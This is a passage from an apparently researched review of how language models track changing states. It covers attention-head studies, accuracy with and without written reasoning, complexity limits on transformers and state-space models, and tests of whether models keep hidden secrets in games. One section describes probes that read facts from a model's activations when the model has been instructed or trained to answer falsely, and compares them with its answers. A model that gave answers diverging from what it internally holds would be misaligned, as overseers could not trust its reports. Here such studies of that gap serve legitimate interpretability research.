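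### How a model removes an object

Stronger evidence for retrieval comes from experiments that changed the activations and observed the effect on the answers. Tang and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. To find which heads matter for a "put" sentence, they replaced the outputs of individual heads with the outputs of the same heads on an altered text. Some heads link the object to the box number in the same sentence. When the question repeats that number, other heads find the earlier mention and pass on the object's position in the text. A final group uses that position to fetch the object and raise its probability.

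Removal needs a different mechanism, because the right answer leaves the object out. A "remove" sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking, even when the question was about a different box. The model seems to tag the object itself as "removed", without linking the tag to a particular box. When the researchers erased this signal from the activations at the object's name, the model listed the object again. A probe could also identify which box the object had left from the activations at the box number, but erasing that signal did not make the model list the object again.

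The shortcut works in the original task because each object exists only once, so an object removed from its box is no longer anywhere in the described world. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 examples for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often answers wrongly omitted an object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
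| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is a questionable test, since a reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The pill example is unambiguous, because a pill vanishes although nothing has happened to it. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about three-quarters of the pill failures, so the tag appears to cause most of them. Llama's near-perfect score on the peach example shows that a larger model can take account of the order of two operations, at least over a short text.

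### Changes whose order matters

Retrieval on demand is easiest when a system can collect the relevant changes without working out the intermediate states. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) compares tasks that differ in this respect. In one, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off, and the last switch that affects a room determines its final state. In another, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and pairs of them swap what they hold. Which objects change hands when "Ana swaps with Ben" depends on the earlier swaps.

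The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, when it answered directly and when it was prompted to reason in writing first.

| Number of changes | Lights, direct | Lights, reasoning | Swaps, direct | Swaps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

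Each figure comes from only 50 cases, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on the lights and 0.33 on the swaps. Without written reasoning, the model was no better than chance after about three swaps, but it was still mostly right about the lights after eight changes. Theoretical work also predicts that transformers will do poorly on long chains of dependent changes unless they write out intermediate steps.

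In a third task, people stand in a line and swap places. When Rezaee and colleagues replaced the swaps with moves of a given number of steps left or right, the models did better, even though they had to do arithmetic. Their written reasoning suggests that they did better because they picked out one person's moves and added them up, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without following anyone else. This is retrieval on demand carried out in writing, which isn't possible with swaps.

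GPT-4o scored at least 0.90 on all three tasks at every length up to ten changes, whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning. But its answers grew longer with the number of changes in both conditions (the correlations were 0.85 and 0.91), so it was probably writing out the steps even when not asked to. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what it can track internally. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing may help because the link between a removal and its box fades from the activations as more operations follow, and written steps shorten how long that link has to last.

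A model that writes out the state can still get it wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared the states that ChatGPT gave after successive steps of a set of instructions. With more steps, ChatGPT more often repeated an old error or changed something that the latest step had not affected. Sometimes an unprompted change happened to restore the correct value, which a test that checks only the final state would count as a success.

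Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues edited conversations about where things are, for example by changing "he didn't" to "he did" or "all" to "some", and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. On the set they edited by hand, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly for 74 per cent of the original conversations and 72 per cent of the edited ones. But it was right on a conversation and all its edited versions only 49 per cent of the time, which equalled the best result among the ten models, most of them small. Some models had a strong bias towards one answer. Llama-3.2-1B was right in 96 per cent of cases where the correct answer was "no" and 11 per cent of those where it was "yes".

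### Do separate answers describe one world?

A model that works out each answer only when a question arrives has no shared record to keep its answers consistent. Suppose a text says that a coin is moved from Box 0 to Box 1. If the model misses the move when asked about Box 0 but catches it when asked about Box 1, it will report the coin in both boxes. A model that updates a record as it reads can also miss the move, but it will then place the coin in Box 0 whichever box it is asked about, so its answers will be wrong but consistent.

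No published experiment appears to test this prediction directly, but one would not be hard to run. Tang and colleagues' dataset already includes a question about each of the seven boxes for every sequence of operations, but they scored each answer separately. A researcher could ask all seven questions and count the objects that the model places in two boxes, or in none when no sentence has removed them. Each question would need its own conversation, because otherwise the model could use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

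The closest existing result concerns facts that never change. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2, on short passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Asked about these six facts one by one, the model got all six right for 93 per cent of the English stories but only 40 per cent of their Spanish translations, although it averaged fewer than one wrong fact per Spanish passage. A model can therefore answer most single questions correctly and still often get at least one fact in a passage wrong. These figures measure errors rather than contradictions, and a wrong occupation need not conflict with any other answer.

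### Reading whole propositions from the activations

Feng and colleagues asked these questions to get a baseline for a new kind of probe, the propositional probe. Most probes look for one fact at a time, but a propositional probe produces a list of statements, such as "Carol lives in Italy" and "Samuel works as a cleaner". It first uses simple linear classifiers to find the names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations at each token. It then has to match each country to the right person, which is harder because the same words appear whether Carol lives in Italy or Samuel does.

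When a text says that Carol lives in Italy, the model's activations at "Carol" and "Italy" share a component that marks them as a pair. To find this component, the researchers erased the pairing from a passage about two people, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small change x to the activations for the people and a small change y to those for the countries, and measured F(x, y), the average probability that the model gave to the right answers. The matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧF identifies the directions in which x and y together raise F, and these directions carry the pairing. When the researchers swapped the contents of just 50 of the 5,120 dimensions between two people, the model swapped the people's countries in its answers.

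The probe's list of facts for the English stories had an overlap of 0.90 with the true facts, where overlap is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The model's own answers scored 0.98. When the prompt began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers fell to 0.48 while the probe stayed at 0.90. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. Its answers then scored 0.00, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

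In both cases, the researchers had caused the wrong answers through an instruction or training. A third experiment studied something closer to an ordinary mistake. The text stated two people's occupations and genders, but the model tended to follow occupational stereotypes instead of the text. The probe's readings showed the same bias less strongly, so the bias affected both how the model linked the facts and how it used them in its answer.

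*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes with answers across several models and datasets, and found that they disagreed mostly where one of them was uncertain. Many of the mismatches seem to come from different ways of reaching a prediction, with no sign that the model was deliberately answering against what it had stored, so they don't justify concluding that models usually hold the right facts and misreport them. Feng and colleagues left changing facts for later work, and their pairing measure did not clearly separate the second and third people in a passage about three. If current models gather facts only when a question requires them, a probe applied to a passage before the question may find the original facts and the "removed" tags, but no up-to-date list.

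### Newer models

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for the largest current reasoning models on the boxes task. GPT-4o's results suggest that a model that reasons in writing can handle ten simple changes, so short versions of these tasks are probably too easy for its successors. It is unknown whether those models still rely on retrieval when they answer without writing out their reasoning.

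*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters can track entities in naturalistic stories, and that models outperform people at this task. Stories may be easier than tests with numbered boxes because they offer more clues. A kettle is likely to be in the kitchen, whereas the contents of a numbered box are arbitrary.

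Smaller recent models, at least, still struggle to track changing facts over long histories. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) introduces StateMemBench to test this ability. Among models given the full history in context, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano scored highest, at 0.277. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.149 with the full history and 0.363 with a system that kept an explicit record of the current state. The full history was hard to beat on questions that only required finding a stated fact. *Evaluating world models in embodied question answering through computational primitives* found a similar difference using recordings of several hours on a campus. A frontier model that accepts both images and text did well when a single moment contained the answer, but its performance fell sharply when it had to carry a state forward from one moment to the next.

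## Which network designs can carry a state forward

A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed stack of layers, so a model with 40 layers has 40 stages in which to work out the present state, however many events the text describes. When each event changes something that the next one acts on, the obvious method is to process the events in order, which takes more stages than the model has if the text is long. Some worlds allow a method that needs fewer stages, but for others there is probably none that works at every length.

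### Shuffled cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps two of them at a time.

| Positions swapped | Cups in positions 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 1 and 5 | E C D A B |

A ball under cup A ends up in position 4. This method takes one step per swap, and no step can begin before the previous one has finished.

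Another method combines the swaps in pairs before looking at any cup. Together, the first two swaps send whatever is in position 1 to position 3, position 2 to 1, and position 3 to 2. The last two exchange 1 with 5 and 3 with 4. Neither result depends on the other, so both can be worked out at the same time. A second round combines them into the effect of all four swaps, which sends position 1 to position 4, as before. Each round halves the number of pieces, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. The method works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. Its intermediate results are rules for rearranging the cups, not arrangements of cups.

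Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can use this kind of tree to follow any finite automaton, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of events. They call any method that needs far fewer layers than events a shortcut.

Some shortcuts need no extra layers as the sequence grows. One layer can tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch by adding up the flips and checking whether the total is odd. Two layers can track someone stepping left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor or the walk. In networks trained on the corridor task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that pick out the moments when the walker is at a wall, as their mathematical construction does.

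The general rule comes from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which breaks automata down into simple parts. An automaton is solvable if its only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that an event can overwrite. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow a solvable automaton through a sequence of any length, though the layers may have to be very wide. An automaton that tracks three or four shuffled cups is solvable, but one that tracks five is not.

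### The limit for five items

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a practical size cannot track the order of five items through every sequence of shuffles, however long, unless two classes of problem that most specialists believe are different turn out to be the same.

The smaller class, TC0, contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. In the larger class, NC1, each gate has two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, like the number of rounds in the cup tree. Earlier work showed that transformers can solve only problems in TC0, provided the number of digits in their arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. In 1986 David Barrington showed that tracking a series of shuffles of five items is NC1-complete,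 which means every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a series of such shuffles. If a fixed-depth transformer could track every such series, TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

Nobody appears to have proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, although AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in November 2026. One was VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) does not list TC0 and NC1 among the newly settled questions. But he now thinks a proof of the more famous P ≠ NP "is not far", so the status of TC0 ≠ NC1 could change quickly too.

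### What trained transformers do

Training may not find a shortcut even when one has been proved to exist. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 events from 19 automata, including shuffles of five items. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. More complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was also erratic, and some runs lost accuracy as they went on.

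The shortcuts were also fragile. In the switch task, half the training inputs were flips, and accuracy fell when the researchers tested a different proportion, probably because this produced totals that were rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a stored state after every token, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

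*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* examined which method the networks learn by training GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five items. The researchers then changed the first permutation in a sequence, restored the original activations for the first few tokens at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of tokens they had to restore grew exponentially with the depth of the layer, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the stretches it has combined, and no model worked through the permutations one at a time.

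Some models used the tree alone. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (the parity), which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five items, and used a tree for the rest. Both kinds were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the tree-only models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Beyond a certain length, the models that computed parity still got it right but gave the wrong arrangement. The order of the training examples alone sometimes determined which method a model learned.

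A network that combines events in a tree does not compute the eighth state from the seventh. At the eighth event it joins events 1–4 to events 5–8, but at the seventh it joins 1–3 to 4–7. A mistake in one grouping could therefore produce two successive arrangements that no single swap connects, which is a causeless change. A network that updates a stored state would at least carry the mistake forward consistently.

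### State-space models

Updating a stored state one token at a time makes training slow, because graphics processors are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, use a simpler update that allows parallel training:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ is a list of numbers that serves as the state, and the matrices Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much of the old state survives and what the input adds. Written out in full, hₜ is a sum over earlier inputs, each multiplied by the matrices that came after it, so a computer can calculate it without processing the tokens in order.

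*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba nevertheless have the same limit as transformers. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba, it varies but is diagonal, so it only rescales each number in the state separately. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute long products of either kind, which keeps the whole network within TC0. Diagonal matrices are poorly suited to the cup example because their product is the same in any order, while the result of the swaps depends on their order.

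Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each: even permutations of five items, a solvable task in which order matters, and addition modulo 60. They looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 per cent accuracy. A simple recurrent network needed one layer for each task, however long the sequences. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, even for the solvable task in which order matters, although fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve it. Either these networks cannot represent the solution or training does not find it. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer, so their stored state had some practical value.

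### Writing the state down

The most widely used remedy is to have the model write out the state after each step, which requires no change to the network. If a model writes "B A C D E" after the first swap, that line becomes part of its input, and the next line depends only on that line and the second swap. Each token the model writes requires another pass through all the layers, so the number of stages of computation grows with the length of the text.

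Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and to give more weight to recent tokens. On the switch task and a task with nested brackets, these networks kept perfect accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. Written reasoning also helped Llama 3 70B follow swaps in the experiment by Rezaee and colleagues. Writing out these steps takes time because the model must produce the tokens one after another, and an error in a written state becomes input to every later step.

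### Updates that can swap

Other remedies change the matrix A in the recurrent update. For the light switch, the state can be a single number that the network multiplies by −1 at each flip and by 1 otherwise. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction, so for a single number it is the multiplier, which here must be negative at each flip. According to *M²RNN* (2026), Grazzi and colleagues proved that state-space models whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues, as is typical of Mamba, cannot track even this switch.

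For the cups, let h be a list of five numbers, with a 1 at the ball's position and 0 elsewhere. A swap of positions p and q is then

hₜ = (I − 2vvᵀ)hₜ₋₁, with v = (e_p − e_q)/√2,

where I is the identity matrix and e_p is the list with a 1 in position p. If the ball starts in position 1, h is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and swapping positions 1 and 2 gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The matrix in brackets is a Householder reflection. It reverses the direction v, which gives it an eigenvalue of −1, and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged.

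One reflection performs one swap, and a product of several can perform a more complicated shuffle in a single update. According to *The Automaton Underneath* (2026), the number of reflections needed for a permutation matrix P is the rank of I − P. Rotating four items through four positions therefore needs three reflections, and rotating five items through five positions needs four. In the paper's experiments, networks generalized to position 512 once they had this many reflections per update, and networks with fewer did not fit the task. With three reflections, accuracy on shuffles of five items was 0.27 by position 32.

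Earlier experiments by Siems and colleagues succeeded with fewer reflections on some tasks, and both results are correct. The 24 permutations of four items match the 24 rotations of a cube, which rearrange its four long diagonals, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. Two reflections are therefore enough if the network only has to identify the permutation, but not if it has to use a simple linear readout to report where a particular item is, because a diagonal has two ends and the readout cannot determine which end stands for the item.

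Matrices like these do not commute, but their products can still be grouped in any way, so a computer can combine them in the same kind of tree used for the cups. Unlike in a transformer, the number of rounds grows with the sequence and does not depend on the number of layers. A fully recurrent network applies a non-linear function after every update, which usually rules out this method of parallel training. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) describes a non-linear update that still permits it. With this update, a network of one or two layers solves the task of even permutations of five items.

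Looping can also add stages. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, without additional weights, which suits the cup tree because every round performs the same operation. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, it would be enough for the number of passes to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of events. The theorem does not guarantee that training would find this solution, and a loop with a fixed number of passes has the same limit as an ordinary transformer.

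A recurrent state also has a fixed size, so it cannot hold every detail of a long text, whereas a transformer can look back at the text itself. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives this trade-off as a reason for combining recurrent and attention layers in one language model.

### Training on several future tokens

Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict the next K tokens instead of only the next one, without changing the finished network's design. This resembles Detkov and Thomson's remedy of hiding intermediate states, because a prediction several steps ahead depends on the result of the steps in between.

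In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it false transitions. They built a tiny network for a world with two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never appears in the data. C and D both lead to E, so learning that A leads to E in two steps strengthened the links from A to both C and D.

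Their correction ties each long-range prediction to the route. Let hₙ be the network's activations after token n, and let ĥₙ,ₖ be the activations from which it predicts the token k steps ahead, uₙ₊ₖ. Training minimizes the average of

Σₖ −log P(uₙ₊ₖ | ĥₙ,ₖ) + 0.1 Σₖ≥₂ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖² + 0.1 Σₖ≥₂ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − E(uₙ₊ₖ)‖²

The first term scores the predicted tokens. The second penalizes differences between the forecast and the network's actual activations at the step before the predicted token. The third pulls the forecast towards E(uₙ₊ₖ), the network's own representation of the correct token.

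Zhong and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to find routes on graphs of 100 nodes. The table gives the similarity of the networks' activations for pairs of histories with the same goal and either the same or different next positions. In a coherent network, similarity should be high when the next position is the same and much lower when it is different.

| Training | Random graph: same position | Random graph: different | Street graph: same position | Street graph: different |
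|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Four tokens | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Four tokens, corrected | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

On the street graph, the gap between the two figures widened from 0.13 to 0.23. On the random graph it narrowed from 0.18 to 0.12, so the training brought histories that should have stayed apart closer together by more than it did those that belonged together. Zhong and colleagues also report fewer illegal shortcuts and greater robustness to disturbances on the Manhattan taxi routes. The TC0 limit still applies because the program discards the extra prediction layers after training, leaving an ordinary transformer. The method can only make training more likely to find a good solution that the network could already represent.

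### How much the limit explains

The theorems apply as sequences grow without bound and imply little about short ones. If each layer could carry out one round of the cup tree, 20 layers would be enough for over a million swaps. In Rezaee and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after about three swaps when it answered without written reasoning. The proven limit cannot explain that failure, because the swaps involved only three people, which makes the task solvable. More likely, the model never learned the right method because ordinary pretraining did not require it.

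Many everyday changes are easier to track than shuffles. "Ana is in the study" establishes where Ana is regardless of what happened before, so a model only has to find the latest sentence giving her location. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's boxes task, which language models can answer by retrieval on demand, is not NC1-complete. Following a story in which five people repeatedly trade coins is NC1-complete. Following a chess game is also NC1-complete if the notation gives only the starting and finishing squares of each move, but it may be easier in standard notation, which also identifies the piece.

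A network whose design can represent a task may still fail to learn it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) trained networks on sequences of up to 60 events and tested them on up to 1,000. A one-layer recurrent network struggled to learn a counter that wraps around at 60, even though it can represent one and Merrill and colleagues' recurrent network had learned the same task. Longer training or different settings might have helped, according to the study. However, a two-layer version of Mamba that permits negative values learned to follow a two-way switch and a four-way dial together, so training can sometimes use the capacity that an extra layer adds.

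Computer code is a more practical test of the theory, because programs often reassign variables in ways that depend on their earlier values. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tasks into transcripts of a program that changes variables and occasionally prints them. Linear recurrent networks designed for state tracking did well on these transcripts, while transformers still failed. But when the transcript did not fully reveal each action, linear networks could do worse than non-linear ones. A network then has to track several possible states and rule some out when the program prints a value, and rescaling the remaining probabilities is not a linear operation.

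## Whether models settle facts they have not stated

Every fact in the tests so far either appears in the text or follows from it. Some games also need a private state, which is a fact that can't be found in the text or inferred from it. In Hangman, for example, the host has to choose a word, keep it out of the conversation and answer every guess from it. A chat assistant that agrees to host the game will usually reply that it has thought of a word.

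Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a language model told to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not pick one. In this game, one player thinks of an object and another tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. In their account, the model gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and each answer rules out some of the objects still possible. When the player gives up, the model names one of those that remain. The physicist John Wheeler described a "surprise" version of the game that also starts with no fixed object, and *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) uses the parallel in a classroom game that shows students how chat models work.

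A player can check this account by asking for the object and then regenerating the reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well, whereas a person who had settled on one object at the start would name it both times. But naming the same object every time doesn't show that the model settled on it early, since it may be the most likely answer at the end.

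### A number between 1 and 10

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to n without saying it, and then asked whether the number was i. Each trial asked about one value of i, and each value had 200 trials. Suppose the model picks a number x with probability P(x) before it sees the question, and then answers honestly. It says "yes" exactly when x = i, so

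P(yes | i) = Σₓ P(x) · P(yes | i, x) = P(x = i).

The model must have picked one of the n numbers, so these probabilities add up to 1 over all values of i, even if it picks some numbers more often than others.

With n = 10, the sums for 17 models ranged from 0 to 1.195. (The paper's table also gives −0.005 for o1-Mini, which must be an error, because probabilities cannot sum to less than 0.) Twelve of the models scored below 0.25, and seven scored exactly 0, which means they denied every number from 1 to 10. If a model has no number in mind and estimates whether a guess would be right, "no" is the best answer to each guess, because each has a nine in ten chance of being wrong. A model that had a number and lied about it would also score 0. A low sum therefore shows only that the model had not chosen a number or did not answer honestly.

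A sum of 1 shows even less, because a model that says "yes" at random one time in ten also gets a sum of 1 without having chosen a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but its sum depended on the range of numbers. It was 2.18 when the numbers ran from 1 to 3, so on average the model confirmed more than two of the three, and 0.08 when they ran from 1 to 20.

The result is harder to interpret at low temperature, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. At a temperature of 0.1, the same GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 8.5 per cent and to 8 in 0.5 per cent, which adds up to 0.985. A model that settled on 7 at the start of almost every game would produce similar results, but so would a model that had not chosen a number and was most likely to say "yes" to 7, a number that people also favour. Only further questions can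 distinguish the two. A model that has settled on 7 should also say that its number is odd, greater than 5 and less than 9.

### Two hundred and fifty questions about one object

In Huang and colleagues' yes-no game about a secret object, the model answered up to 250 questions comparing the object with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A run ended when no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o averaged 74.55 questions before contradicting itself, and it answered all 250 in 13.5 per cent of runs. GPT-4o-mini averaged 41.43 questions and never reached 250.

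A player with an object in mind needs only one comparison per question, however long the game lasts, while a player without one has to check each answer against all the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues therefore expected a model without an object to contradict itself. To test this explanation, they gave GPT-4o the correct rankings of the objects, told it at every question which object it had, or did both.

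| What the researchers supplied | Average questions before a contradiction | Runs with no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| Rankings | 55.34 | 3.0% |
| The object | 68.33 | 21.0% |
| Rankings and the object | 87.81 | 27.5% |

They conclude that the main difficulty is keeping a hidden object in place. The last row of the table is evidence against this. When the prompt contains both the object and the rankings, nothing is hidden, and the model only has to compare two positions on a list for each question. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of runs. If the risk was the same at every question, a 13.5 per cent success rate corresponds to one contradictory answer in about 125 questions, and a 27.5 per cent success rate to one in about 194. Removing the need to keep a hidden object in place therefore prevented only about a third of the contradictory answers.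 The rest look like ordinary mistakes, which a model has many chances to make in a game of 250 questions.

The researchers also adapted a mind-reading trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then repeat, reorder and discard them in steps which guarantee that the last number left equals one set aside earlier. Eleven models that answered directly reported matching numbers in 0 to 26 per cent of games, and five reasoning models did so in 36 to 100 per cent. These scores are weak evidence of when a model chose its numbers, because a reasoning model can pick all four when the final question arrives and work through the steps then. A model can also pass by answering "7" twice, because the score requires only that the two reported numbers match.

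### Hangman with forked conversations

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, designed a test that is harder to pass by luck or by carefully checking earlier answers. A program played Hangman against a model for four turns, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, it asked for the secret word. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word, chosen from five candidates that were all supposed to fit the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the candidate it had revealed in the first branch and reject the other four. The branches shared no text after the split, so the model could not use its answer in one to stay consistent in another.

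A model can fail by revealing the word during the game, by confirming other words as well as its own, by denying its own word and confirming another, or by denying all five words. The researchers also used a diagnosis exercise, in which the model privately chooses a medical condition and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Hangman: plain | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private memory | Diagnosis: plain | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private memory |
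|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

The plain models received only the public conversation. They could reason before each reply, but the researchers deleted that reasoning after every turn, which they describe as standard practice in chat services in 2025. In the "reasoning kept" version, all earlier reasoning stayed in the context. In the "private memory" version, the model had a short note that the player could not see. After every turn, a second call to the model rewrote the note. This call also received that turn's reasoning, so a word chosen there could go into the note.

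These models can host Hangman if they can keep the word in a note. The note usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's results hardly changed when the researchers split the conversation after two, six or eight turns. Models passed 76 to 100 per cent of Hangman games when a program made them rewrite the note every turn, compared with 12 to 78 per cent when they chose when to rewrite it. Four existing memory systems passed 0 to 14 per cent, because they store and retrieve what the conversation contains, and it never contained the word.

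The private memory helped much less in some of the diagnosis games. Qwen3-32B passed only 18 per cent of them. It often named the condition during the conversation, and a private note cannot prevent that. Qwen3-235B did better with all its reasoning than with the note, so the note may have left out something the model needed.

The researchers also tried Hangman on commercial assistants in November 2025. Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning, picked GALAXY in its first turn. When the player guessed the letter A, the next summary gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. The model had chosen a word but did not retain it. An assistant's ability to keep a secret word therefore depends on its interface as well as its network, and a service that carries reasoning from one turn to the next could avoid this failure.

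### What the impossibility proof covers

Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that no agent limited to the public conversation can do what the game requires. Let H be the conversation so far and x the player's next message. A public-only agent draws its reply from a distribution π(· | H, x), which depends on nothing else. For each possible secret s, the rules of the game determine the correct reply R(s, H, x). The proof concerns two requirements:

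- consistency: for some fixed secret s, every reply equals R(s, H, x);
- openness: until the rules of the game leave only one possible secret, some other secret s′ also fits H.

Suppose that two secrets, s and s′, both fit the conversation so far, H. Some question x has different answers for the two, such as "Is there an A?" for GALAXY and JUNGLE. The agent must reply R(s, H, x) if the secret is s and R(s′, H, x) if it is s′. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply from the same distribution, which cannot match two different fixed answers. The researchers conclude that consistency must fail for at least one of the secrets.

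A host could have ten six-letter words numbered from 0 to 9, count the letters in the player's opening message, and use the last digit of the total to pick a word. "Let's play Hangman" has 15 letters, so the secret is word 5. The host keeps no notes, so at every guess it recounts the letters and answers for word 5. Its replies depend only on the public conversation and are always consistent, and other words in the dictionary can still fit the blanks. This host meets both requirements, so the theorem is false under its current definitions.

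The proof goes wrong when it compares two cases that have the same conversation but different secrets. For this host, the same opening always gives the same word, so the second case never occurs. The argument holds when several secrets are actually possible given the same public text, such as when an agent picks a word at random and keeps no record of it.

The proof does not cover a choice, even a random one, that the public text records in code. For example, the host could choose its greeting at random and let the greeting determine the word, though players who worked out the code would then know the word. Shanahan and colleagues mention a coded record in the visible conversation and a hidden monologue as ways for a model to commit to an object.

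A language model with a strong favourite behaves a little like this host. GPT-OSS-120B often chose sarcoidosis as its hidden condition, which probably explains some of its passes in the diagnosis games. It passed 26 per cent of them as a plain model and 50 per cent with Mem0, a memory system that works from the public conversation. But a model with a favourite can still fail if it also confirms other candidates. In Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B had an even stronger preference for "planet", yet the plain model passed only 12 per cent of games, mostly because it said "yes" to several words.

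Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) check this more directly in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They had models pick one of ten numbers, or one of ten entities such as animals, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked in a separate branch of the conversation which item the model had picked. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, so the same conversation should always produce the same reply. A model that worked like the letter-counting host would name the same item each time.

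The models did not settle facts they had not stated. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent of turns with entities. The figures for ByteDance's Seed-1.6 were 17 and 11 per cent. Nearly every game included at least one change. The models' replies depended on the whole conversation, not just the opening.

Luo and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B somewhat more consistent by training it with a penalty whenever its probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from those it gave when first asked. The share of turns on which it changed its answer fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but it still changed its answer at least once in 95 per cent of games.

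### Late reports and early choices

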